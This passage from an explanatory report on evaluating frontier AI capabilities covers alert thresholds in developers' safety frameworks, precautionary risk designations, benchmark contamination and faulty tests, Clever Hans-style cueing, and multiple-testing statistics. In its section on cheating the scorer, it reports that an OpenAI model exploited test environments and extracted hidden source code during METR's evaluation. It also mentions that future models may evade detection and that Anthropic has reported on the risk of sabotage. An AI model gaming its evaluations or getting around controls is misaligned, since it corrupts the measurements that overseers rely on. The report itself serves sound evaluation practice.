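If the capability is present, holding the release is the best option, at a cost of 10. Releasing normally then has a regret of 90, and releasing with safeguards has a regret of 10. If the capability is absent, holding the release has a regret of 15. Releasing with safeguards has the smallest maximum regret, so the developer should choose it. A developer who looked only at the worst possible cost would hold the release, because its worst cost is 15, compared with 20 for releasing with safeguards.

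The result is sensitive to the invented losses. If the safeguards were weaker and left a loss of 30 instead of 20, the largest regret from using them would rise to 20, and holding the release would become the preferred choice. People who disagree about the probabilities may also disagree about these losses.

In robust decision making, the method of Lempert and colleagues, analysts would use the same table to find the assumptions under which each option fails. Safeguards have the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of the capability is between about 5% and 52%. After one positive result, the experts in the earlier table with base rates from 0.5% to 5% put that probability between 8% and 49%, so they would all choose safeguards. The expert who started at 10% now puts it at 67% and would hold the release, but even by that expert's figures, the expected loss from choosing safeguards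 is only about 3 units higher. The group can therefore agree on what to do without agreeing on how likely the capability is. A full analysis would vary the losses as well as the probability, over thousands of combinations, to find those that make safeguards a bad choice.

An adaptive plan also specifies what should happen next. Planners choose signposts, which are facts to monitor, and triggers, which are the values that set off an action they have already prepared. For a model released with safeguards, one signpost might be its success rate at breaking into a simulated company network. The trigger could be the first complete break-in without human help, and the action could be to allow only vetted customers to use the model, starting within a day. The plan should also include triggers for relaxing the safeguards, such as two clean results from separate teams, because otherwise a temporary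 precaution can easily become permanent.

### Margins below the capability threshold

Many developers set the alarm threshold below the capability threshold so that they have time to act. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets a lower "alert threshold" for each level, and a model that reaches this threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a similar scheme, with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable levels.

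The margin has to cover whatever might change or go wrong between the test and real use. The developer may improve the model before the next full assessment. Other people may put more effort into elicitation than the developer's testers did, which Google DeepMind gives as a reason for conservative tests. Suppose the capability threshold is 70 points, models usually gain 5 points between assessments, and outsiders with better tools can add another 4. The alarm threshold should be no higher than 61, and lower than that to allow for chance variation in the score.

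In practice, developers struggle to measure these quantities. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company recorded in its log of policy changes that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

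Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests are an example of a margin in practice. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older version of the company's benchmark, which met the alert threshold. It solved none of the 13 challenges in the newer version from start to finish, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. The older challenges could hardly distinguish Gemini 3 Pro from a much stronger model, since it had left only one unsolved. The newer, harder set gave better grounds for the company's conclusion, but the company still kept safeguards in place.

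The company's framework also lets it raise the alert threshold if a model has reached it but remains far from the critical level and poses an acceptable risk. The company can lower the threshold if faster progress has made the margin too small. Raising a threshold is reasonable when the old test has become too easy, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company raised it for that reason or because a valuable model had crossed it.

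A change of method can have the same effect. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN risks. The company then revised its framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. The later Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions but did not reach the alert threshold under the revised framework. The new method may well be better, because answering questions correctly is very different from making a weapon. The company could let outsiders judge by publishing results for both models under both methods. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes the 2026 version as an improvement overall but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

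### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Even with a margin, a developer may finish its tests without knowing whether a model has reached the capability threshold, so it needs a default for unclear results. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A doubtful result therefore counted in favour of stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set, called ASL-3, for its relevant models as a precaution. These safeguards mainly address chemical and biological weapons, and they include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

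OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks with tools such as a computer terminal. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that it had no definitive evidence of this ability but would treat the launch as High anyway. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review.

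In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI then gave gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model in its GPT-5 family, the same biological designation, again without definitive evidence. In February 2026, it took the same approach to cybersecurity, treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High.

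A precautionary designation is different from a detection. In these cases, "High" describes how OpenAI decided to treat the model and does not prove that a novice could use it to make a weapon. Google DeepMind uses a clearer label when its evidence is inconclusive, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level), and applies safeguards accordingly.

Further work sometimes settles the question. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for CBRN risks, but later analysis convinced the company that it had not. By contrast, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that, after several days of internal evaluations and consultation with experts, the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. On 18 August,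 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed it did. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover flaws that nobody knew about and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, with no need for step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. (Whether it is also AGI is a separate question.)

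An early alarm allowed OpenAI to take precautions during the 25 days between the first announcement and the designation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the "cannot rule out" finding led OpenAI to expand its safety tests, slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. If OpenAI had waited for a firm conclusion, that work could have continued for more than three weeks on a model it later judged to be Critical. If Astra had turned out like Deep Think, the same steps would have delayed the work with little benefit. We can't tell from one case of each kind how often such alarms prove correct, and in both cases the developer judged its own model.

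### The zone of ambiguity

For some capabilities, more testing has not settled whether a model has reached a given level. Anthropic gave this as one reason for replacing its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original policy relied on if-then commitments, which required specified safeguards once a model reached a specified capability level. Anthropic had hoped that crossing such a level would also be a clear public event, with evidence that could persuade governments and other companies to act.

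Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that it had found the capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its main example is biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either, because making a biological weapon takes laboratory skills that question-and-answer tests don't measure.

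The quick tests have lost most of their d′, the signal detection measure of how well a test separates models above the capability threshold from those below it. If models on both sides get nearly full marks, moving the pass mark won't help. The obvious remedy is a more realistic test. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people handle real biological materials, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Google DeepMind had the same problem with Gemini 3 Pro and drew on preliminary results from a laboratory trial that had used an earlier Gemini model.

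The ability to do AI research has also become harder to rule out. Anthropic's former policy set a threshold, AI R&D-4, at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise depended on comparing a new model with a known one, which is much easier than judging whether a system can replace a junior researcher.

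When Anthropic was unsure, it applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to do the same. The company also gave two reasons for rewriting the policy that were unrelated to measurement: the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the higher-level safeguards alone. Better tests would not have removed either problem, so the zone of ambiguity explains only part of the rewrite.

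The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still lists capability thresholds, but Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months that cover capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards together. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The older policy had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

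An unfinished laboratory trial is easier to take into account in a report than with a pass mark, because the report's writers can explain how much weight they gave each piece of evidence. But fewer results now require a particular response. If no one specifies in advance which test result would require action, a company under commercial pressure can keep finding reasons to continue, and outsiders will struggle to show that it broke its word. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in most of the policies they reviewed, which used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

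Revision can also make thresholds clearer. Anthropic's February policy set its threshold for novel weapons at AI systems that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applied the threshold to any model that a well-resourced team could use to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Evaluators would still find this hard to test safely, but they could at least compare teams with and without such a specialist on harmless stand-in tasks.

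### What a precautionary alarm costs

The argument for a precautionary alarm is strongest when missing a dangerous capability would be catastrophic and the response is cheap and easy to reverse. Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and that having to meet the standard led it to build better classifiers. It doubts that costs will stay reasonable at higher levels. A developer can add a filter within weeks and remove it later, but protecting a model from the best-equipped state hackers may be impossible without government help. A false alarm that required such protection would be very expensive.

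Restrictions also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and could slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's API will stop. A security engineer trying to repair a flaw may lose the tool when it would be most useful. These disruptions recur every day while the restriction lasts, so a developer weighing the harm of a false alarm should count them over that whole period.

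Alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alarms that are usually false, is harder to measure. With a base rate of 2%, about 73% of the alarms from the test described earlier would be false. An alarm that never stops causes a similar problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all met Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical level. So did Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the part of its model card that ConductAtlas reproduces. These were not false alarms, since the company deliberately set the alert threshold below the critical level. But after four models in a row, staff learn little from another alert. They would learn more about how close each model is to the critical level from the number of harder challenges it can solve.

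In the 100-point test, a more cautious threshold makes an alarm weaker public evidence. A threshold of 47 points catches 99% of capable models but also flags a quarter of the models without the capability. If 2% of models have the capability, only about 7% of alarms are for capable models. Raising the threshold to 63 points increases that share to about 61%, but the developer then misses a quarter of the capable models. The low threshold may well be right for deciding on safeguards, but a government that hears the alarm has good reason to ask for more evidence before it restricts a whole industry.

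Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by setting a low threshold for safeguards the developer can reverse and a higher one for publicly claiming that the capability is present. They should report the capability as "not ruled out" if the model meets only the low threshold, and as "established" if it also meets the higher one. A "not ruled out" finding should include a review date, the name of whoever can lift it, and the evidence that would be enough to do so. At the review, the developer should have to justify either keeping or removing the safeguards, because it may have released a stronger model by then.

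## False positives: how a system can seem more capable than it is

Before evaluators report a capability as established, they have to rule out other explanations for the result. People were failing to do this long before computers. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed able to do arithmetic, keep track of dates and understand German. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, concluded that nobody was using tricks.

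The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then sent the spectators away, brought in other questioners, sometimes used blinders to stop Hans seeing the questioner, and had some people ask questions they could not answer themselves. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right (89%) when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 (6%) when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst noticed that questioners grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax. The questioners did not know they were giving this signal, and Pfungst found that he gave it himself even when he tried not to.

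The commission had looked for fraud, but there was none. Pfungst's two main tests support each other. The horse might have failed with blinders on because they upset it, but that wouldn't explain why it also failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Someone who coaxes an answer out of a chatbot may be cueing it, as von Osten cued his horse. If they ask "are you sure?" after each wrong answer and stop at the right one, the score partly reflects their own knowledge. Evaluators can prevent this with fixed prompts and automatic scoring, or with a tester who doesn't know the answers. A large drop in the score under those conditions suggests that the original tester was contributing to it.

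### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents it in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. The test has 500 problems, each based on an issue that programmers have since fixed in an open-source software project. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix that passes hidden tests.

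In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Many tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests covered bugs that the description had left out.

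The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the hard ones. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that was not in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so from a problem's identifier alone. GPT-5 had the answers, much like Hans's questioners, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions had not revealed too much.

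Contamination raises scores, while tests that reject correct work lower them. The two errors can partly cancel out and still leave the ranking wrong. Suppose 16 of every 100 problems have tests that a model can pass only if it has memorized the original fix. Model A solves 80% of the sound problems and has memorized no answers, so it scores 67. Model B solves only 70% of the sound problems but has memorized 12 of the 16 original fixes, so it scores 71. The benchmark underrates A by 13 points, overrates B by 1 and ranks the weaker model first.

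OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers reviewing the tasks separately identified 249.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes were probably undeserved, because some tests accept an incomplete fix. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A model may also have guessed what a strict test required, or already had the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the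 benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Evaluators can look for contamination by giving a model only a problem's identifier and asking for the answer, as OpenAI did. They can also compare the model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. A sharp fall on newer problems of similar difficulty suggests that the model relied on memory. New questions that the testers keep private avoid most contamination, but they are expensive to write.

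Faulty tests are harder to find automatically, and engineers need to read the ones that models pass as well as the ones they fail. OpenAI's February audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than too lenient.

### Cheating on the scorer

A model can also gain points by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

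METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

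| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

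Counting every cheat as a failure can underrate Sol, because it might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheats as successes gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

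METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was probably the best judgement available, but evaluators who rely on the trend will have trouble spotting a model that breaks it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

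To catch cheating, evaluators have to read the records of successful runs, close any loopholes and run the affected tasks again. They should also publish their instructions to the model, because METR believes the wording can affect how often a model cheats. If a later model seems to cheat less, that is only limited reassurance, since METR warns that future models may have learned to avoid detection.

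A successful cheat is also evidence of an ability other than the one being tested. A model that finds source code its testers tried to hide has shown some skill at getting around controls, even if its programming score is invalid. The safety team should pass that result to whoever is testing for cyber capabilities.

### Discoveries that were not new

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists many of them as solved or open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, and Weil has since deleted his post.

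"Open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, as The Decoder explained. In an earlier post, the mathematician Mark Sellke had more carefully described the problems as "listed as open". GPT-5 had usefully found solutions that a specialist had missed. This was evidence that the model could search the literature, but Weil had presented it as evidence that the model could solve unsolved problems.

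Two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake two months later. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 on Christmas morning, believing that an AI model had solved it first. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

Forgotten solutions are common on this list. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported searching 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. It solved four and found old solutions to nine more. Anyone who wants to claim a new result from the list should first search the literature and ask specialists. Proof-checking software can't replace this step, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

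Human help can also make a model seem more independent than it is. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to believe that the problem was easier. Price also gives each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. A report of the result should describe this help. But Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions, so, like Pfungst's questioners who did not know the answer, he could hardly have hinted at a correct proof.

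### The enzyme dispute

In a dispute that began in September 2026, it is harder to tell who contributed what. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited the company's Claude model with a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave a group of Claude agents five examples and asked them to search genetic databases for interesting new ones.

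According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates, of which 20 made the final selection. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic has not yet established what the new system does.

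Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, he said, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper on the system with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that journalists reviewed messages and figures documenting his research and his conversations with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed that his group had discussed the enzymes with Mestre for years. Mestre doubted that the agents could have found such a rare system so quickly, and was struck that they had used data from the same 2022 experiment as his team.

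Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic had acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found that pattern more than a year earlier.

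He also accepts that he can't show Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed. He thought the agents had used their own judgement about what was interesting, which he called a real shift from asking a model to analyse a particular dataset.

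What the result shows about Claude's capability depends less on who found the system first than on what information Claude had. If the agents reached an unpublished result without any hint of it, they showed the ability that Anthropic claimed, even though Mestre found it earlier. If his material had reached the model, or if the biologists had steered the agents towards these viruses, the result would show much less. There is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work, but without the full prompts and logs, outsiders can't check how much direction the agents received.

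Anthropic could publish both. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training data ends before Mestre shared his drafts. If that model found the system, his drafts could not explain the result, but if it failed, it might just be weaker because it is older. Testers could also ask Claude to describe the system without access to the databases, as OpenAI did with the programming problems. They should include public documents in any search for a leak, because a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering the enzymes in 2023, and patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months.

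### Picking the best of many results

Even if every test is sound, evaluators who run enough of them will get false alarms by chance. Suppose a model has none of 40 dangerous capabilities, and evaluators run one test for each. If the tests are independent and each has a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%. On average, there would be two.

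The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 40 tests below 5%, it limits each test to a false-positive rate of 0.125%. The correction works even if the tests are not independent, but it causes more misses. On the 100-point test from the previous section, it would raise the alarm threshold from about 56 to 70 points and reduce sensitivity from 91% to 49%.

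The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. For each test, evaluators calculate a p-value, the probability that a system without the capability would score at least as high. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. They find the last p-value at or below its limit, and flag that result and every one ranked before it.

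If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.003, 0.0045 and 0.03, the Bonferroni correction flags only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the results Benjamini–Hochberg flags will be false positives. This makes it a sensible way to choose which results to investigate further. Before making a public claim about one capability, evaluators should probably use Bonferroni or repeat the test.

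A developer who tries many prompts or harnesses and reports the best score has the same problem, even with a single test. Suppose scores on the 100-point test vary between runs only by chance. A model without the capability then has about a 2% chance of reaching 60 points in one run. The chance that its best score reaches 60 points is 21% with 10 runs and 60% with 40 runs.

Reporting the best run is reasonable if the alarm threshold accounts for the number of runs. With 10 runs, a threshold of about 68 points would bring the false-positive rate back to about 2%, and a capable model would almost always reach it at least once. The best of many scores may be the right measure of misuse risk, since an attacker can also try repeatedly. But the developer has to state how many attempts it made, including abandoned ones. If it can't, someone should rerun the best-scoring prompt and harness on new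 questions and report only that score.

Selection has a different effect when outsiders can check each success. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. A valid proof remains valid however many other attempts failed, so the nine solutions are not false positives. But readers who saw only those nine would overestimate the agent's success rate, which was less than 3%.

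The enzyme search is closer to the statistical problem, because anyone who examines 3,500 candidates will see some odd patterns by chance. Mestre says that the RNA genes in this system are difficult to distinguish from random sequences. However, the agents reported that a microbe infected with the viruses produced high levels of the RNA, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Only laboratory work can show what the system does.

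### Explaining away real advances

A sceptic who knows all these causes can find a reason to dismiss almost any result, and may miss a real advance. For example, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly partly because some of the remaining problems had tests that rejected correct answers. A sceptic could have taken the slow rise as a sign that AI programming was levelling off.

False claims that AI had solved Erdős problems were followed by real solutions within months, so the October claim did not show that such announcements were always hype. On 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture.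 Nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof and its importance in a companion paper, where one of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

There are fair objections to these successes. Human mathematicians improved substantially on the unit distance result within weeks. Most Erdős problems belong to areas of mathematics that have proved more accessible to language models than others, which is a good reason not to generalise to the rest of the subject. But no result could have changed the mind of someone who said in 2025 that AI could not solve an open problem, then that the problem had to be important, and later that the solution had to be definitive.

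Sometimes a standard needs to change, as it did for chess after Deep Blue's victory. OpenAI was also right to stop using a benchmark once its audit had found specific defects and shown how they affected scores. An objection raised only after a system succeeds, without evidence that the alleged flaw affected the result, deserves much less weight.

Before a test, evaluators can write down which result would change their minds and which other explanations they will check. If the checks don't support another explanation, evaluators should accept the result under the existing criterion and save any new requirement for the next test. Weak evidence also adds up, which a sceptic will miss by treating each piece as worthless. Five independent successes, each only twice as likely if the capability is present as if it is absent, multiply the odds that it is present by 32.

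### Signs and checks

The last two rows of this table are faults that hide a real capability.

| Cause | Telltale sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Cues from the tester | The system succeeds only with certain questioners or after follow-up questions | Use fixed prompts, or a tester who doesn't know the answers |
| Contamination | The model knows details that the question doesn't contain, or does worse on newer questions | Use new or private questions, and ask for the answer from the identifier alone |
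| Lenient tests | Incomplete work gets full marks | Have experts read the tests and a sample of passing answers |
| Cheating on the scorer | The estimate changes greatly with the treatment of suspicious runs | Read the records of successful runs, close the loopholes and repeat the tasks |
| Unreported human help | The announcement leaves out the prompts or the choices people made | Publish the full prompts and logs, and let outsiders repeat the work |
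| Mistaken novelty | The only evidence that a result is new is its place on a list of open problems | Search the literature and ask specialists before announcing it |
| Selection | The developer gives a best score without the number of attempts | Count every attempt, correct the threshold and rerun the winning set-up on new questions |
| Overly strict tests | Strong models keep failing the same few questions | Have experts check whether the tests reject correct answers |
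| Moving the standard | Critics raise an objection only after a success | Record the criterion and the possible objections before the test |

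## What a negative test result proves

A model can fail a test of something it is able to do. If it fails every attempt, it may lack the capability, or it may succeed so rarely that the testers stopped too soon. It may also have needed better tools or a larger budget. A negative result is useful only if the test could have distinguished between these explanations.

### What zero successes can rule out

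Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with n failures, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 paper. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. With more than 30 attempts, the rule matches the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point, according to *The First Positive* (2000). With fewer attempts, evaluators should use the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That formula gave the 14% bound on the false-positive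 rate when none of 20 older models set off the alarm.

The rule is a useful check on impressive records. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper bound is 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The new one could cause them up to twelve times as often and still be consistent with this record. If it caused them at the same rate as the old one, there would be no reactions among 167 patients about 78% of the time.

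For a dangerous capability, even a low upper bound on the success rate may not be reassuring, because an attacker can try repeatedly. After 100 failed attempts in testing, a success rate of 3% remains possible. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule of three also uses no information from before the test. Based on the old agent's risk, Winkler and colleagues assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper bound is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three. AI evaluators rarely have such a good starting point. They could use an older model's success rate, but it is a weaker guide because developers build new models to do better than old ones.

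Using the upper bound on a test's false-positive rate is not always cautious, because it can lead evaluators to dismiss a real alarm. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. With that figure, and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, the chance that Casey had it was under 2%. With the paper's best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3%. The upper bound made a serious diagnosis look about a third as likely.

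### How much a null result should change beliefs

The rule of three gives a bound, but it doesn't show how far the result should shift someone's opinion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that shift for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. The paper is a preprint from a security vendor's laboratory, and it deals with how often models produce harmful output, which is slightly different from what they can do.

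Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts with the hypothesis that it does so on 0.05%. Testers try 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, and see no harmful output. They would see none about 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is 0.59 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards give the higher one a probability of about 44%.

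The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common problems. If the rate of harmful output is either 1% or 0.5%, finding none in 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. The table lists how many prompts without harmful output would reduce the odds by different amounts.

| Rates compared | To halve the odds | To reduce them tenfold | To reduce them a hundredfold |
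|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

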